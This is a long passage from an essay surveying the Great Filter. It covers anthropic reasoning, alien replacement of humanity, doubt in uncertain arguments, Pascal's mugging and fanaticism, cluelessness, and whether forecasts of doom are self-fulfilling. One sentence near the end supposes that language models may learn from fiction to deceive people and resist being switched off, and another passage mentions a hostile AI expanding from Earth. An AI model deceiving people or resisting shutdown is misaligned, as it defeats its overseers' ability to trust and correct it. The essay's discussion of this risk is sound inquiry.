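The policy adds 0.05 spreading civilisations in both worlds. The late-filter world has 500 times as many civilisations making the choice, but each gains only one 500th as much. The same cancellation applies to Olson and Ord's finding that SIA divides the prior for *q*, the chance that a human-stage civilisation spreads, by *q*. If what a civilisation can achieve is proportional to *q*, weighting each value of *q* by its stakes multiplies by *q* and restores the original prior.

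Finnveden concludes that ordinary evidence about which scenarios are likely should guide our priorities, without any adjustment for the number of observers. Suppose this evidence puts the chance of a late filter at 10%, and we must choose between two projects. The first improves our chance of spreading by a tenth only if the filter is early, and the second only if it is late. With the numbers in the table, SIA raises the probability of a late filter to about 98%, so someone who looked only at that figure would choose the second project. Once we include the stakes, the first project is nine times as good as the second.

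Tristan Cook's much more detailed 2022 model for the Center on Long-Term Risk shows a similar effect. Cook drew a million possible universes at random. In the one that best fitted the evidence under SIA, about 2.5% of civilisations like ours spread. The figure was about 90% in another universe Cook describes, which people should bet on if they use anthropic decision theory and want to maximise total value. These are single examples, but they show that high stakes can lead people to base a decision on worlds very different from those most likely under SIA.

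The cancellation depends on several assumptions, some of which are easy to doubt. Two are that civilisations in our position choose alike and that a second spreading civilisation is worth as much as the first. A person who cares about the average quality of life will reject the second assumption.

It also assumes that the policy improves each civilisation's chance by the same proportion in both worlds. If the policy instead added one percentage point to every civilisation's chance, it would produce five extra spreading civilisations in the late-filter world and only 0.01 in the early-filter world. If it had no effect on a late filter, all its value would come from the early-filter world. We know too little about the obstacle to say which of these is closest to the truth.

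Finally, nearly all the value has to lie in the far future. Relieving a headache does as much good in a civilisation that will soon die out as in one that will survive, so a policy of relieving headaches does 500 times as much good in the late-filter world. Finnveden acknowledges that people who care only about those alive today should expect most of their influence to come from worlds where civilisations rarely spread, and says he doesn't know what this means in practice. One consequence is that the cancellation can't settle how to divide our effort between the present and the far future. With even odds on the two worlds in the table, counting all the civilisations makes relieving headaches about 250 times as valuable as it would be if there were only one, while the value of helping civilisations spread stays the same.

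### Would anyone else fill the space?

If other civilisations are spreading too, humanity's extinction might not leave its share of the universe empty. Finnveden simulated this with civilisations that expand at 80% of the speed of light, using SIA or anthropic decision theory to estimate how common they are. On average, by the time our probes arrived, other civilisations had taken 95% of the space we could reach. Of the 5% that we reached first, others would eventually have taken 64% if we had never set out, and 36% would have stayed empty. When he varied the speed, the timing of planet formation and other inputs, the 64% figure ranged from roughly 50% to 80%.

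Losing 95% of the reachable universe matters less than it sounds, because estimates of how much the future could contain already differ by many powers of ten. Someone's decision about how hard to work against extinction depends more on what aliens would do with our 5% if humanity died out, and on how she values an alien civilisation compared with one from Earth.

| Value of an alien civilisation in the same space | Value of preventing our extinction, compared with a universe where nobody would replace us |
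|---|---|
| The same as ours | 36% |
| Half of ours | 68% |
| Zero | 100% |
| As bad as ours is good | 164% |

Nobody has any evidence about which row is right. Humans may be more likely than aliens to share our values, but we can't say how much more likely. The table also assumes that whoever arrives first keeps the space without a fight.

Cook tested how much conclusions about whether other expanding civilisations exist depend on the method of reasoning. His model combines uncertainty about the number of hard steps in evolution, the habitability of different stars, the speed of expansion and several other factors. The table gives the resulting weight on our being alone in the observable universe, for three starting views about how easily intelligent life evolves. The figures in the two rows for anthropic decision theory show how heavily to bet on being alone rather than how probable it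 is.

| Method | Life evolves easily | Middle view | Life rarely evolves |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| Anthropic decision theory, total value | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Anthropic decision theory, average value | 70% | 89% | 94% |
| Self-sampling assumption, counting observers in civilisations like ours | 64% | 85% | 92% |

The method matters far more than the starting view about life. Someone who wants to maximise total value should act as if others will almost certainly claim part of the space, while someone who cares about average value should mostly act as if nobody will.

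Even that contrast depends on further assumptions. Cook found that if wars between expanding civilisations are likely enough, people who care about the total should act as if they are alone, because a war would destroy much of what they could gain in a crowded universe. If civilisations can trade on very good terms, people who care about the average should act as if they have neighbours. The figures in the bottom two rows also depend on whether planets around small, long-lived stars are habitable. Under different starting assumptions, in which some planets stay habitable for at least 30 billion years, the self-sampling figure drops to 59%.

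Both models leave out the most severe late filters. Finnveden assumes that at least one in 10,000 civilisations at our stage will spread, and Cook assumes at least one in 100. If the true figure were one in ten trillion, few others would be likely to fill the space either, however common life was. The possibility that others would replace us would then be no reason to care less about our own survival, although our chance of spreading would also be tiny.

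The way humanity ends also affects who could replace it. A pandemic that killed every human would leave the galaxies free for other civilisations, and perhaps for another intelligent species from Earth, which should stay habitable for about a billion years. A hostile AI that expanded from Earth would take that space. Preventing the AI disaster is nearly three times as valuable as preventing an equally likely pandemic if one accepts Finnveden's 64%, values alien civilisations as highly as our own and considers the AI's future worthless. The two would be equally valuable if no other civilisation would ever use the space.

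## How much weight can such uncertain arguments bear?

Figures such as Finnveden's 64% depend on long chains of assumptions about evolution, spaceflight and how to reason from our own existence. Critics doubt that anyone should act on such results. Some of their objections apply to any argument that might contain a mistake, while others apply only to arguments that start from near-total ignorance.

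### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability is only as good as the argument behind it. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the claim that the argument is sound. The probability we want is then:

P(*X*) = P(*X* given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* given not *A*) × P(not *A*)

They were mainly thinking of reassuring reports, such as those on the safety of particle colliders. Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it does. Her own estimate should be just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. She has good reason to allow for flaws. Biomedical journals retract only about 6 papers in 100,000, but one estimate suggests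 they would retract between 1 and 10 in 1,000 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones.

The same formula limits how much a grim argument should raise our estimate of the risk. Suppose an argument for a late filter implies a 99% chance of doom. Someone gives the argument a 20% chance of being right, and would put the risk at 10% without it. Her estimate should then be 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.10, or about 28%, which is nearly three times her original figure but far below 99%.

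As Ord and colleagues note, doubt about an argument lowers very high estimates and raises very low ones, and it changes the most extreme ones most. If ten trillion civilisations reached our stage and one spread, a typical civilisation's chance was one in ten trillion. But someone who is 90% sure of that reasoning, and would otherwise give humanity an even chance, should put our chance of spreading at 5%. Almost all of that 5% comes from the possibility that the reasoning is wrong. To reach an estimate as low as one in a million, they would have to put the chance of a mistake at no more than one in 500,000.

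Ord and colleagues suggest assessing an argument's theory, model and calculations separately to decide how far to trust it. In Grace's argument, the theory is the self-indication assumption (SIA), and the model describes where observers live and what stops them from spreading. Someone might give SIA a 40% chance of being right and, because the model leaves out simulated observers, give it only a 50% chance of being adequate if SIA is right. If she is 99% sure of the arithmetic, her confidence in the whole argument is about 20%, and rechecking the arithmetic would hardly change it.

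Pessimists can reply that they have more than one argument, but a second argument adds little if the same mistake would undermine both. If two unrelated arguments each imply 99% doom and she trusts each at 20%, there is a 36% chance that at least one is sound, which would raise her estimate from 28% to about 42%. The arguments for a late filter are related, though. Hanson's and Grace's, for example, both start from the silent sky, and both are weakened if civilisations can spread without our noticing.

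The formula can also mislead someone who counts the same evidence twice. The 10% must be the probability she would assign if she learned that the argument was unsound. If she took the figure from experts who had already allowed for the Great Filter, it is too high for this purpose.

### Ignorance is not a probability

All of this assumes that we can give a probability to anything, even when we know nothing about it. Norton (2010) disagrees in *Cosmic Confusions*. He distinguishes evidence against a claim from evidence that has no bearing on it, and argues that probabilities can't represent the difference. The probabilities of all the possibilities must add up to 1, so if there are a great many and we spread probability over them because we have no reason to favor any of them, each gets a tiny share, just as it would if we had strong evidence against it.

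Norton's example is a universe unconnected to ours, in which a physical constant could have any positive value. We have no reason to expect a value between 0 and 1 rather than between 1 and 2. We know just as little about the constant's square root, so the same is true of it. But if the root lies between 1 and 2, the constant lies between 1 and 4. The ranges from 1 to 2 and from 1 to 4 therefore both deserve the same support as the range from 0 to 1, even though one is only part of the other. Ordinary probabilities can represent this only if the range from 2 to 4 has a probability of zero. Norton concludes that when we are completely ignorant, we should give every such range the same neutral value, and that these values don't add up as probabilities do.

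People who use probabilities anyway are liable to commit what he calls the "inductive disjunctive fallacy". They join enough possibilities they know nothing about, and the combination comes out nearly certain. He thinks Bostrom commits this fallacy in concluding that we probably live in a simulation.

Estimates of the filter can go wrong in the same way. Suppose someone knows nothing about how often life begins, and treats every order of magnitude from 1 down to 10⁻²⁰⁰ per planet as equally likely. With 10²² planets, only rates in the top 22 of those 200 orders of magnitude would lead us to expect life anywhere, so she is 89% sure that life is too rare for us to expect any. If she had stopped at 10⁻³⁰, she would be only 27% sure. Neither figure is based on any knowledge of chemistry. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord can answer that they were not completely ignorant, because they used chemistry to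 set their range. But chemistry gives much less guidance on how to spread the probability within that range.

Norton also reworks a version of the doomsday argument that counts years instead of births. A process has lasted *t* years so far and will last *T* years in all. The usual analysis assigns a probability of 1/*T* to our being in any particular year, which makes a short *T* look more likely. We meant to assume only that no year is special, but we get 1/*T* by also requiring the probabilities of the *T* years to add up to 1. If we drop that requirement, every *T* greater than *t* fits our evidence equally well, and we have learned only that the process didn't end sooner.

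He accepts probabilities where some fact justifies them. A card dealt from a pack has a 1 in 52 chance of being the ace of hearts only because somebody shuffled the pack first. As critics of the doomsday argument say, no such process assigned us at random to this century.

Norton's caution has drawbacks. He admits that nobody has a complete logic that covers both neutral and unfavourable evidence, and a government that knows only that its evidence about a late filter is "neutral" can't tell whether a shelter is worth a million dollars or a trillion.

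### Many priors instead of one

A less drastic remedy keeps probabilities but does not require a single prior. Benétreau-Dupin (2014), in *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles*, represents an ignorant person's beliefs by a set of priors. That person updates each prior in the usual way and holds firm opinions only where the results all agree.

He applies this to a forecast by the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott. Gott treats your birth rank *r* as random and uses a prior in which the total number of humans is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude. Gott concludes, with 95% confidence, that the total will be below 20*r*. With about 117 billion births so far, the limit is about 2.3 trillion, which humanity would reach in some 16,000 years at today's birth rate.

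Benétreau-Dupin replies that ignorance gives us no reason to prefer Gott's prior to others that decline more slowly. A prior that stays almost flat up to ten billion times *r* raises the limit from 20*r* to about three billion times *r*. Other priors in the broad set he describes raise it further still, so the set as a whole gives no limit. However, none of the priors in the narrower family he writes out as an example raises the limit above 20*r*.

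Someone who reasons this way about the Great Filter might find that the probability of a late filter ranges from 1% to 80% across her priors. She can no longer say that a late filter is likely or unlikely, but she still has to decide what to do. Suppose she must choose between two equally expensive projects. General safety work cuts the risk of extinction by 2 percentage points if there is no late filter and by 1 point if there is. Work aimed at a late filter cuts the risk by 3 points if there is one and does nothing otherwise.

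| Expected cut in risk | If a late filter is 1% likely | If it is 80% likely |
|---|---|---|
| General safety work | 1.99 points | 1.2 points |
| Work aimed at a late filter | 0.03 points | 2.4 points |

Either project is better than nothing on every prior, so she can conclude that much without knowing which prior is right. The choice between them depends on her decision rule. If she prefers a project only when every prior favours it, she has no preference between the two. If she compares the worst figure for each project, she chooses general safety work, and if she compares the best, she chooses work on the filter. Benétreau-Dupin lists several such rules, and philosophers have not agreed on one.

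Norton also rejects sets of priors, which he sees as an attempt to use additive quantities to imitate a non-additive logic. *The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much* (Benétreau-Dupin, 2014) argues in reply that Bayesians can use sets of priors to express ignorance without abandoning their methods. It accepts most of Norton's account of ignorance, but would change or drop his requirement that neutral evidence support a claim and its denial equally.

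### Would a Roman have foretold the end?

If doomsday reasoning is sound today, it should have been sound for people in the past. On PRB's estimates, roughly 9 billion people had been born by 8000 BC and 55 billion by AD 1. A farmer using Gott's rule in 8000 BC would have expected fewer than 180 billion humans in all, and a Roman using it in AD 1 fewer than 1.1 trillion. Humanity has not yet passed either limit, but at today's birth rate it would pass the farmer's in about 450 years and the Roman's in about 7,000.

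Gott claimed only 95% confidence for his rule, so its failure for the first six billion or so people, who lived more than 50,000 years ago, isn't a good objection to it. Whatever the final total turns out to be, the rule is wrong for the first 5% of humans and right for the rest.

Leslie's way of arguing, which starts with particular totals and updates on birth rank, looks worse. Suppose our Roman gives even odds to totals of 100 billion and 100 trillion. Her birth rank is 1,000 times as probable if the smaller total is right, so she becomes 99.9% sure of it. She would be wrong, because humanity passed 100 billion births some two centuries ago.

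A defender can say that she was unlucky. In a history of 100 trillion people, only one in a thousand is among the first 100 billion, but somebody has to be. But suppose there were 2,000 possible histories, half with 100 billion people and half with 100 trillion. Everyone among the first 100 billion in any history would be 99.9% sure of the smaller total, yet only half of them would be right. The rule does give the right answer to 99.9% of all the people in these histories, but nearly all of those people were born after the first 100 billion and could already rule out the smaller total.

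People who accept the self-sampling assumption (SSA) will object to this count because it adds up people across possible histories, and only one history is real. Counting that way follows the rival self-indication assumption (SIA). So the Roman's mistake is a problem for SSA only if you already have some sympathy for SIA.

The Great Filter argument is harder to refute this way. If the farmer had said that species at his stage almost never spread through space, ten thousand years of survival would not have refuted him, since humanity still has not spread through space. He would have been wrong only if he had added that humanity would soon die out.

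The physicist Ken Olum proposed a cosmic version of the test in 2004. If the universe is infinite and some civilisations grow enormous, most observers live in enormous civilisations, and a typical observer should expect to be in one. But we live on a single planet. Olum took this as a sign that something is wrong with anthropic reasoning, though a pessimist could conclude instead that civilisations hardly ever grow large, which would mean a late filter. Norton thinks the prediction itself was a mistake. If we have no idea which observer we are, the fact that most of them live in large civilisations gives us no reason to expect that we do. On his view, our civilisation's small size needs no explanation and doesn't support the pessimist.

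### Can anyone foresee what people will discover?

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict the course of history:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how knowledge will grow. If we could work out today what people will discover only tomorrow, we would have discovered it today.
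3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

The physicist David Deutsch applies a similar argument to forecasts of doom in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls a forecast a prediction if it follows from a good explanation, and a prophecy if it claims to know what nobody can know yet. Someone playing Russian roulette can calculate her chances because she knows the possible outcomes. Civilisation's future depends on knowledge that people have yet to create, so we don't know the possible outcomes. Deutsch therefore rejects the astronomer Martin Rees's estimate that civilisation has only an even chance of surviving this century. He also holds that people can solve any problem, given the right knowledge, unless the laws of physics forbid it.

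This is a powerful objection to fatalism. To be sure that nothing humanity could do would get it past the filter, a fatalist would need to know what people will never discover, and he could know that only from a physical limit.

But Hanson reasons about how often civilisations succeed, whatever they discover, so his argument doesn't depend on foreseeing any discovery. If trillions of civilisations made unforeseeable discoveries and almost none of them spread, then those discoveries didn't save them. An insurer can predict roughly how many houses will burn down without knowing which ones, but she has records of past fires, whereas we have no record of any civilisation but our own. New knowledge can also be dangerous, and the filter might itself be a discovery.

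A more practical reply is that we have to use probabilities, however rough. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the engineers who feared for the space shuttle Challenger had no large statistical trials to draw on. People managing risks often have to rely on imprecise and disputed estimates based on expert judgement. They can't avoid this when they have to choose and doing nothing is one of the options.

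Suppose a shelter is worth building only if the chance that people will need it is above one in a thousand. A government that decides against it on the grounds that nobody can know the chance acts just as it would if it thought the chance was lower. It doesn't need an exact figure, only a view about whether the chance is above one in a thousand. Deutsch would rather people build up wealth and knowledge in general, since these help against dangers nobody has thought of. That may well be better than a shelter, but to show this he would have to compare the unknown dangers with the known ones.

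### Tiny chances of enormous stakes

The government's threshold falls as the stakes rise, which is a problem when the stakes are astronomical. In Bostrom's story "Pascal's Mugging", a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet and promises a huge reward tomorrow. Suppose Pascal thinks there is one chance in a quadrillion that the man will keep his word. If the mugger promises a million quadrillion extra days of happy life, Pascal gains a million days on average by handing over the wallet. However small Pascal thinks the probability is, the mugger can promise a reward large enough to make up for it.

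*Big Bang, Low Bar* sets this objection aside in the case of AI because the probabilities of disaster that people give are far from tiny. Someone who puts the risk of doom at 28% can set it aside for the same reason. But one person or project may still change the risk by only a tiny amount, and much of the case for acting depends on multiplying that change by an enormous future.

Most people who do this are maximising expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adding up the results, and choosing the option with the highest total. The obvious way to refuse the mugger is to give up this rule for very small probabilities. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that any alternative to the rule has unwelcome consequences.

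They imagine you are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 99.9%. That seems a good trade, so you accept. He then offers a hundred years at 99.9% of that probability, and so on. After 50,000 trades you hold a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and you die that night.

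Each trade looked like an improvement, yet the whole series looks like a disaster. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value such gambles must do one of three things:

- It is *reckless*: it gives up any certain good, however great, for a tiny enough chance of something sufficiently better.
- It is *timid*: at some point it refuses to accept a very slightly lower chance of success in return for a prize as large as you like.
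- It denies that if one option is better than another, and that option is better than a third, the first must be better than the third.

Timidity sounds like common sense, yet it has the strange consequence that the value of preventing a nuclear war can depend on events in places we can't see or affect. Timid theories usually put an upper limit on how good things can get. If many civilisations are already flourishing in distant galaxies, the universe may be close to that limit, so saving ours would add almost nothing. Recklessness has problems too. Beckstead and Thomas argue that a reckless theory will rank any chance of an infinite reward, however small, above any certain finite reward.

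Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, accepts the reckless conclusion, which he calls fanaticism. In his main example, you can give $2,000 to a charity that will certainly save someone from malaria, or to research that has a tiny chance of letting infinitely many blissful lives exist in the far future. Maximising expected value favours the research, even if its chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰. Wilkinson admits that this clashes with his intuition, but he doesn't trust intuitions about small probabilities. He notes that jurors are as ready to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as they are when the chance is 1 in a million.

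Wilkinson argues from principles weaker than maximising expected value, such as that doubling the value of every outcome in two gambles shouldn't change which gamble is better. Anyone who accepts this principle but rejects fanaticism has to be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability, at some point preferring an almost worthless prize to an astronomical one because it is very slightly more likely. Wilkinson adds that if we reject fanaticism, what we ought to do today could depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt, even though nothing we do can change that.

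Not everyone finds this persuasive. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) finds that the general principles behind the arguments from distant places and times conflict with fanaticism, unless we apply them only to gambles with finitely many outcomes. *In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett) treats the preference for tiny chances over sure things as an apparent counterexample to expected value and looks for a more moderate rule. *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (Tarsney, 2026) allows reasonable people to differ a good deal in how much weight they give to long shots, and rules out only the extremes. For example, someone who never lets a small enough change in probability outweigh a modest sure benefit can make a long series of apparent improvements and end up exactly where she started.

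### What if we ignore very small chances?

The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed in 1714 treating very small probabilities as zero. This deals with the mugger, but the results depend too much on how finely we describe the outcomes. "Ten more years of happy life" may have a 50% chance, while each exact way those years could go has a chance close to zero. If we described outcomes that finely and ignored every one below some threshold, we might ignore all of them.

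Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, which ranks the outcomes of a gamble from worst to best and sets aside only a small share at each end, except to break ties. Suppose the share is one in 10,000. How this affects work against a late filter depends on how sure we are that there is one:

- Someone certain of a late filter puts humanity's chance of success at one in ten trillion. A project that raised it to 1.1 in ten trillion would make no difference to her decision, because she ignores success altogether.
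- Someone who is 90% sure of the argument puts the chance at 5%. She can't ignore success, so even a minute improvement in its probability counts in full, and an enormous future can still make it worth a great deal.

Ignoring small chances therefore supports giving up only for people who are almost certain that the argument for doom is correct. It also limits our obligations to the far future less than its supporters hope. According to a summary, Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* argues that the far future can still matter most even if we discount small probabilities.

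Another reason for caution comes from the formula for flawed arguments. Suppose someone calculates that a project reduces the risk of extinction by one part in a trillion. The chance that she has overlooked some way the project increases the risk is surely much larger than that. If the harm could be as large as the benefit, she can't be confident that the project does more good than harm, however large the future is.

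### Not knowing where our acts lead

That worry applies to far more than cosmic projects. Greaves's *Cluelessness* describes someone who helps an old woman across the road. By delaying other people a little, he probably changes which children they conceive, and so everything those children and their descendants do. These effects will almost certainly matter more than the help he gave, and he has no idea whether they will be good or bad.

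Greaves thinks this kind of ignorance is harmless. For every story in which helping the woman leads to a future dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which *not* helping her does. The two cancel out in expectation, so the decision can rest on the foreseeable effects.

Greaves is more troubled by cases where there are real but conflicting reasons to expect large effects. A charity that hands out bednets saves children from malaria. It also changes the size of the population, perhaps for generations, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. It may also affect how much health care citizens demand from their governments. These arguments don't mirror each other, so we can't assume they cancel out. She suggests that a set of priors, only some of which favour the bednets, may describe our position better than a single prior.

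In *Maximal Cluelessness*, Andreas Mogensen argues that this uncertainty is a problem for people who put the far future first. Suppose we may choose any act unless another is better on every prior we hold. If we are uncertain enough about the long run, this rule permits almost anything. Mogensen finds no convincing theory of choice that takes the uncertainty seriously, gives the far future its full weight and still supports the priorities that effective altruists usually recommend.

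Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, is less worried about attempts to do good in the near term. He uses David Lewis's distinction between sensitive causation, where an effect depends on many details that could easily have been different, and insensitive causation, where the effect would have followed in a wide range of circumstances. A bednet would protect the child under it in a fairly wide range of circumstances, but whether saving that child leads to a war in three centuries would depend on countless other events. Friederich thinks the distinction helps separate troubling ignorance from harmless ignorance. It is less useful, though, to someone whose whole purpose is to affect the distant future.

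### Acts that are good either way

The philosopher Peter Singer has a simpler answer. In an essay republished by Common Dreams (2021), he says that when we try to prevent extinction, we should choose "means that also further the interests of present and near-future people". He takes seriously the idea that we live at the "hinge of history", when our choices could decide whether life spreads through the galaxy. But he worries that such a vast goal could make present suffering look trivial and excuse almost anything, as visions of the future did for Lenin and Stalin. He argues that helping people escape poverty and get an education is as likely as almost anything else to improve the outcome if this is the hinge of history, and will still do some good if it isn't.

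This advice suits people who can't decide how far to trust an argument about why we see no signs of alien civilizations. They can follow it without a precise prior and without the risk of sacrificing living people to a mistake in cosmology. It isn't completely safe, since Greaves's bednet example shows that even saving a child has long-run effects we can't add up, but Singer's approach at least secures a benefit we can see.

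It also leaves out precautions that are useful only if a particular danger is real, such as checking whether a physics experiment could destroy the planet, which does little for anyone's income or schooling. And it doesn't settle how much to give up when the project with the surest benefits isn't the one that reduces the risk most.

Suppose a foundation can afford one of two programmes. A vaccine programme would save 200,000 people now and cut the risk of extinction this century by one in 100,000. A programme of safety checks would cut that risk by one in 10,000 if an argument for a late filter is sound, and otherwise do nothing. With 8 billion people alive, the vaccines would save an expected 280,000. The checks would save an expected 800,000 if the argument is sound, or 160,000 if the foundation gives it a 20% chance of being sound. If the foundation counts only people alive today, it should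 choose the checks only if it puts that chance above 35%. If it cares mainly about a long future, the threshold falls to 10%, though Singer's advice favours the vaccines in every case.

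## Do predictions of doom lead people to act or to give up?

People choosing between vaccines and safety checks need a forecast of the risk, but publishing one can change the risk. The forecast may prevent a disaster by alarming people into taking precautions, or make one more likely by convincing them that nothing will help.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A prediction can be self-fulfilling, which means it helps to make itself true, or self-defeating, which means it helps to make itself false. In the classic example of a self-fulfilling prediction, depositors hear that a sound bank is about to fail and rush to withdraw their money, which makes the bank fail.

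In 1954 the economist Herbert Simon asked whether a pollster can publish an accurate election forecast if the forecast changes how people vote. Suppose 55% of voters would support a candidate if nobody published a poll. Some voters like to back a winner, so she gains a fifth of a point for each point by which a published poll puts her above 50%. If the pollster publishes 55%, she gets 56%. If he corrects his figure to 56%, she gets 56.2%. But if he publishes 56.25%, his forecast is accurate, because she gets exactly 56.25%.

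Simon proved that an accurate figure always exists, provided that a small change in the published figure never causes a sudden jump in the vote. On a square graph with the published share along the bottom and the actual share up the side, the curve runs from the left edge to the right. If it has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal, where the two shares are equal. The curve may meet the diagonal more than once, so for the bank, "everyone will withdraw" and "hardly anyone will withdraw" can each be accurate if published.

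Real polls seem to influence how people vote. *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls* reports a survey experiment in which people became more likely to vote for a party when they learned that it was gaining support. The experiment found no sign of sympathy votes for losing parties.

The same reasoning applies to forecasts of disaster. The table gives invented figures for two societies. In one, every 10 points of forecast risk prompts precautions that cut the actual risk by 5 points. In the other, every 10 points of forecast risk discourages people enough to raise the actual risk by 5 points.

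| Published risk | Actual risk if people take precautions | Actual risk if people lose heart |
|---|---|---|
| None published | 60% | 30% |
| 40% | 40% | 50% |
| 60% | 30% | 60% |
| 100% | 10% | 80% |

If people respond to a forecast of disaster by taking precautions, the only accurate forecast is a 40% risk, but exaggerating the risk to 100% would leave them much safer. If they respond by losing hope, a forecast of 60% is accurate, but only because publishing it doubles the risk from 30%.

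Sometimes no published forecast can be accurate. Suppose people take precautions only when the published risk is above 50%, and the precautions cut the actual risk from 80% to 10%. Then any published figure up to 50% is too low, and any higher figure is too high.

### Inevitable because everyone thinks so

Traditional fatalism holds that the outcome was settled from the start. Neo-fatalism, a recent variant, holds that what people do and expect can also gradually make an outcome inevitable. Suppose an urn holds one red ball and one blue, and you repeatedly draw a ball at random and put it back with another of the same colour. The share of red balls eventually settles at a value that, at the start, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. After a thousand draws, the share will probably stay within about three percentage points of its current value. The outcome is then nearly fixed,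 even though it wasn't inevitable at the start.

Belief that AI will transform the economy may work in a similar way. Students train for the new jobs, entrepreneurs start companies and governments pay for infrastructure because they expect the change. Anyone convinced that it can't be stopped has no reason to try to stop or redirect it. So a person who wants the change can promote it while appearing only to predict it. Fisher and Severini (*Making AI Inevitable*, 2025) argue that disputes about whether artificial general intelligence will transform society are mainly philosophical disagreements about how technology changes history, and much less about the technology itself. If they are right, people who call the transformation inevitable rely on a view of history that others can reasonably reject.

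Some people also worry that predictions about AI could affect how AI systems behave. Language models train on text that includes many stories of machines deceiving people and resisting being switched off, and they might learn to do the same.

People's expectations can affect only some outcomes. Confidence can't build a machine that physics forbids, and believing in a late filter can't change what happened to other civilisations. But that belief could stop people here from solving a problem they could otherwise have solved.

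### Why listen to the bad forecast?

The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that bad forecasts deserve more weight than good ones, an approach he called the "heuristics of fear". Philopedia's *The Imperative of Responsibility* explains that when a technology could be catastrophic, he thinks the possibility of irreparable harm outweighs speculative promises of progress. According to Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, Jonas also thought that people make such predictions to prevent what they predict.

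Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose an evacuation costs $1 million and prevents a loss of $1 billion if the disaster comes. If only one warning in a hundred is right, heeding a hundred warnings costs $100 million and ignoring them costs $1 billion. It is therefore better to evacuate every time, even though ninety-nine of the evacuations achieve nothing.

The rule of avoiding the worst outcome is less helpful when caution could also lead to disaster. Giving up a dangerous technology might leave humanity unable to stop a plague, so the rule gives reasons both for and against giving it up. To choose, we have to compare how likely the two disasters are.

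### Treating the catastrophe as certain

In *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy thinks people ignore warnings because they can't bring themselves to believe what they know. *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024) describes an international poll from May 2012 in which one person in seven said the end of the world was near, and 8% expected it that December, when the Mayan calendar reset. Few of them seem to have acted on that belief, for example by taking out large loans they expected never to repay.

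Dupuy retells a parable by the philosopher Günther Anders. Noah is tired of giving warnings that nobody takes seriously, so he puts on sackcloth and ashes as if in mourning. A crowd asks who has died. He tells them that they have, and that it happened tomorrow. That evening a carpenter comes to his workshop and says, "Let me help you build an ark, so that it may become false."

Dupuy's "enlightened doomsaying" is a method of treating a catastrophe as certain in order to prevent it. *Diabolical Diagramming* (2022) sets out his reasons. We usually picture the future as a tree with many branches, some of which avoid the disaster, which lets us assume we will end up on a safe one. Dupuy proposes instead that we think of the future as fixed, like the past, and look back on the present from a moment after the catastrophe. He calls this "projected time". He claims only that this view of time is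 consistent and would make us act, not that it is true.

A warning that leads people to prevent a disaster looks false afterwards. If the flood never comes, people will mock Noah for predicting it. On Dupuy's reading, the prophet Jonah ran away because he foresaw that the people of Nineveh would heed his prophecy and repent, and that God would then spare the city, making the prophecy look false.

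Dupuy answers by quoting Jonas, who wrote of such alarmists, "To have been wrong may have been their merit." He adds that, on the ordinary view of time, the warning described what would have happened without precautions, so it was never strictly a prediction. Radio reports of traffic jams are similar, since they are meant to send drivers another way. But he thinks this view of time is also why warnings fail to move people. In projected time, by contrast, the prophecy has to remain true. *Diabolical Diagramming* gives a simplified version in which the catastrophe always lies ahead, and people can only keep postponing it, perhaps for a very long time. Dupuy avoids making the catastrophe the fixed point, partly because people who thought it was inevitable might do nothing.

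The parable doesn't really support projected time. The carpenter comes because he thinks an ark could make the prophecy false, so he must believe that everyone will drown *unless* they build one. That is an ordinary conditional warning, skillfully delivered. If he had thought his death was certain, he would have had no reason to come.

People can sometimes check a conditional warning afterwards. Suppose engineers say that a river will rise five metres and flood a town unless the town builds a wall. If the river rises five metres and the wall holds, nobody could fairly call the engineers alarmists. A warning about a late filter would be much harder to check, because nobody knows what the danger is or what averting it would look like.

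### What people do with bad news

In the largest experiment on gloomy messages, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 interventions or to a control group that read a literary passage. One intervention was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change. The researchers then measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share climate information on social media, and how much of a tedious number-searching task participants completed. Each page they completed, up to eight, paid for a real tree.

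The gloomy message raised willingness to share by 12.1%, more than any other intervention. But people who saw it planted fewer trees than the control group, and it reduced support for climate policies among those who weren't already strongly convinced of climate change. All the effects on attitudes were small. The intervention that raised belief the most, which made climate change feel closer, raised it by only 2.3 points on a 100-point scale.

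The researchers mention that the gloomy message may have reduced tree planting by making it feel futile. But the interventions that reduced planting also took the longest, so participants may have had less time left for the task. Once the researchers allowed for this, five interventions increased planting, though the gloomy message wasn't one of them. More than half of the control group planted the maximum number of trees, which left little room for any message to increase planting.

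These effects are hard to predict by intuition. In a linked study, academics and members of the public tried to predict how each intervention would affect American participants, and neither group accurately predicted the effects on tree planting.

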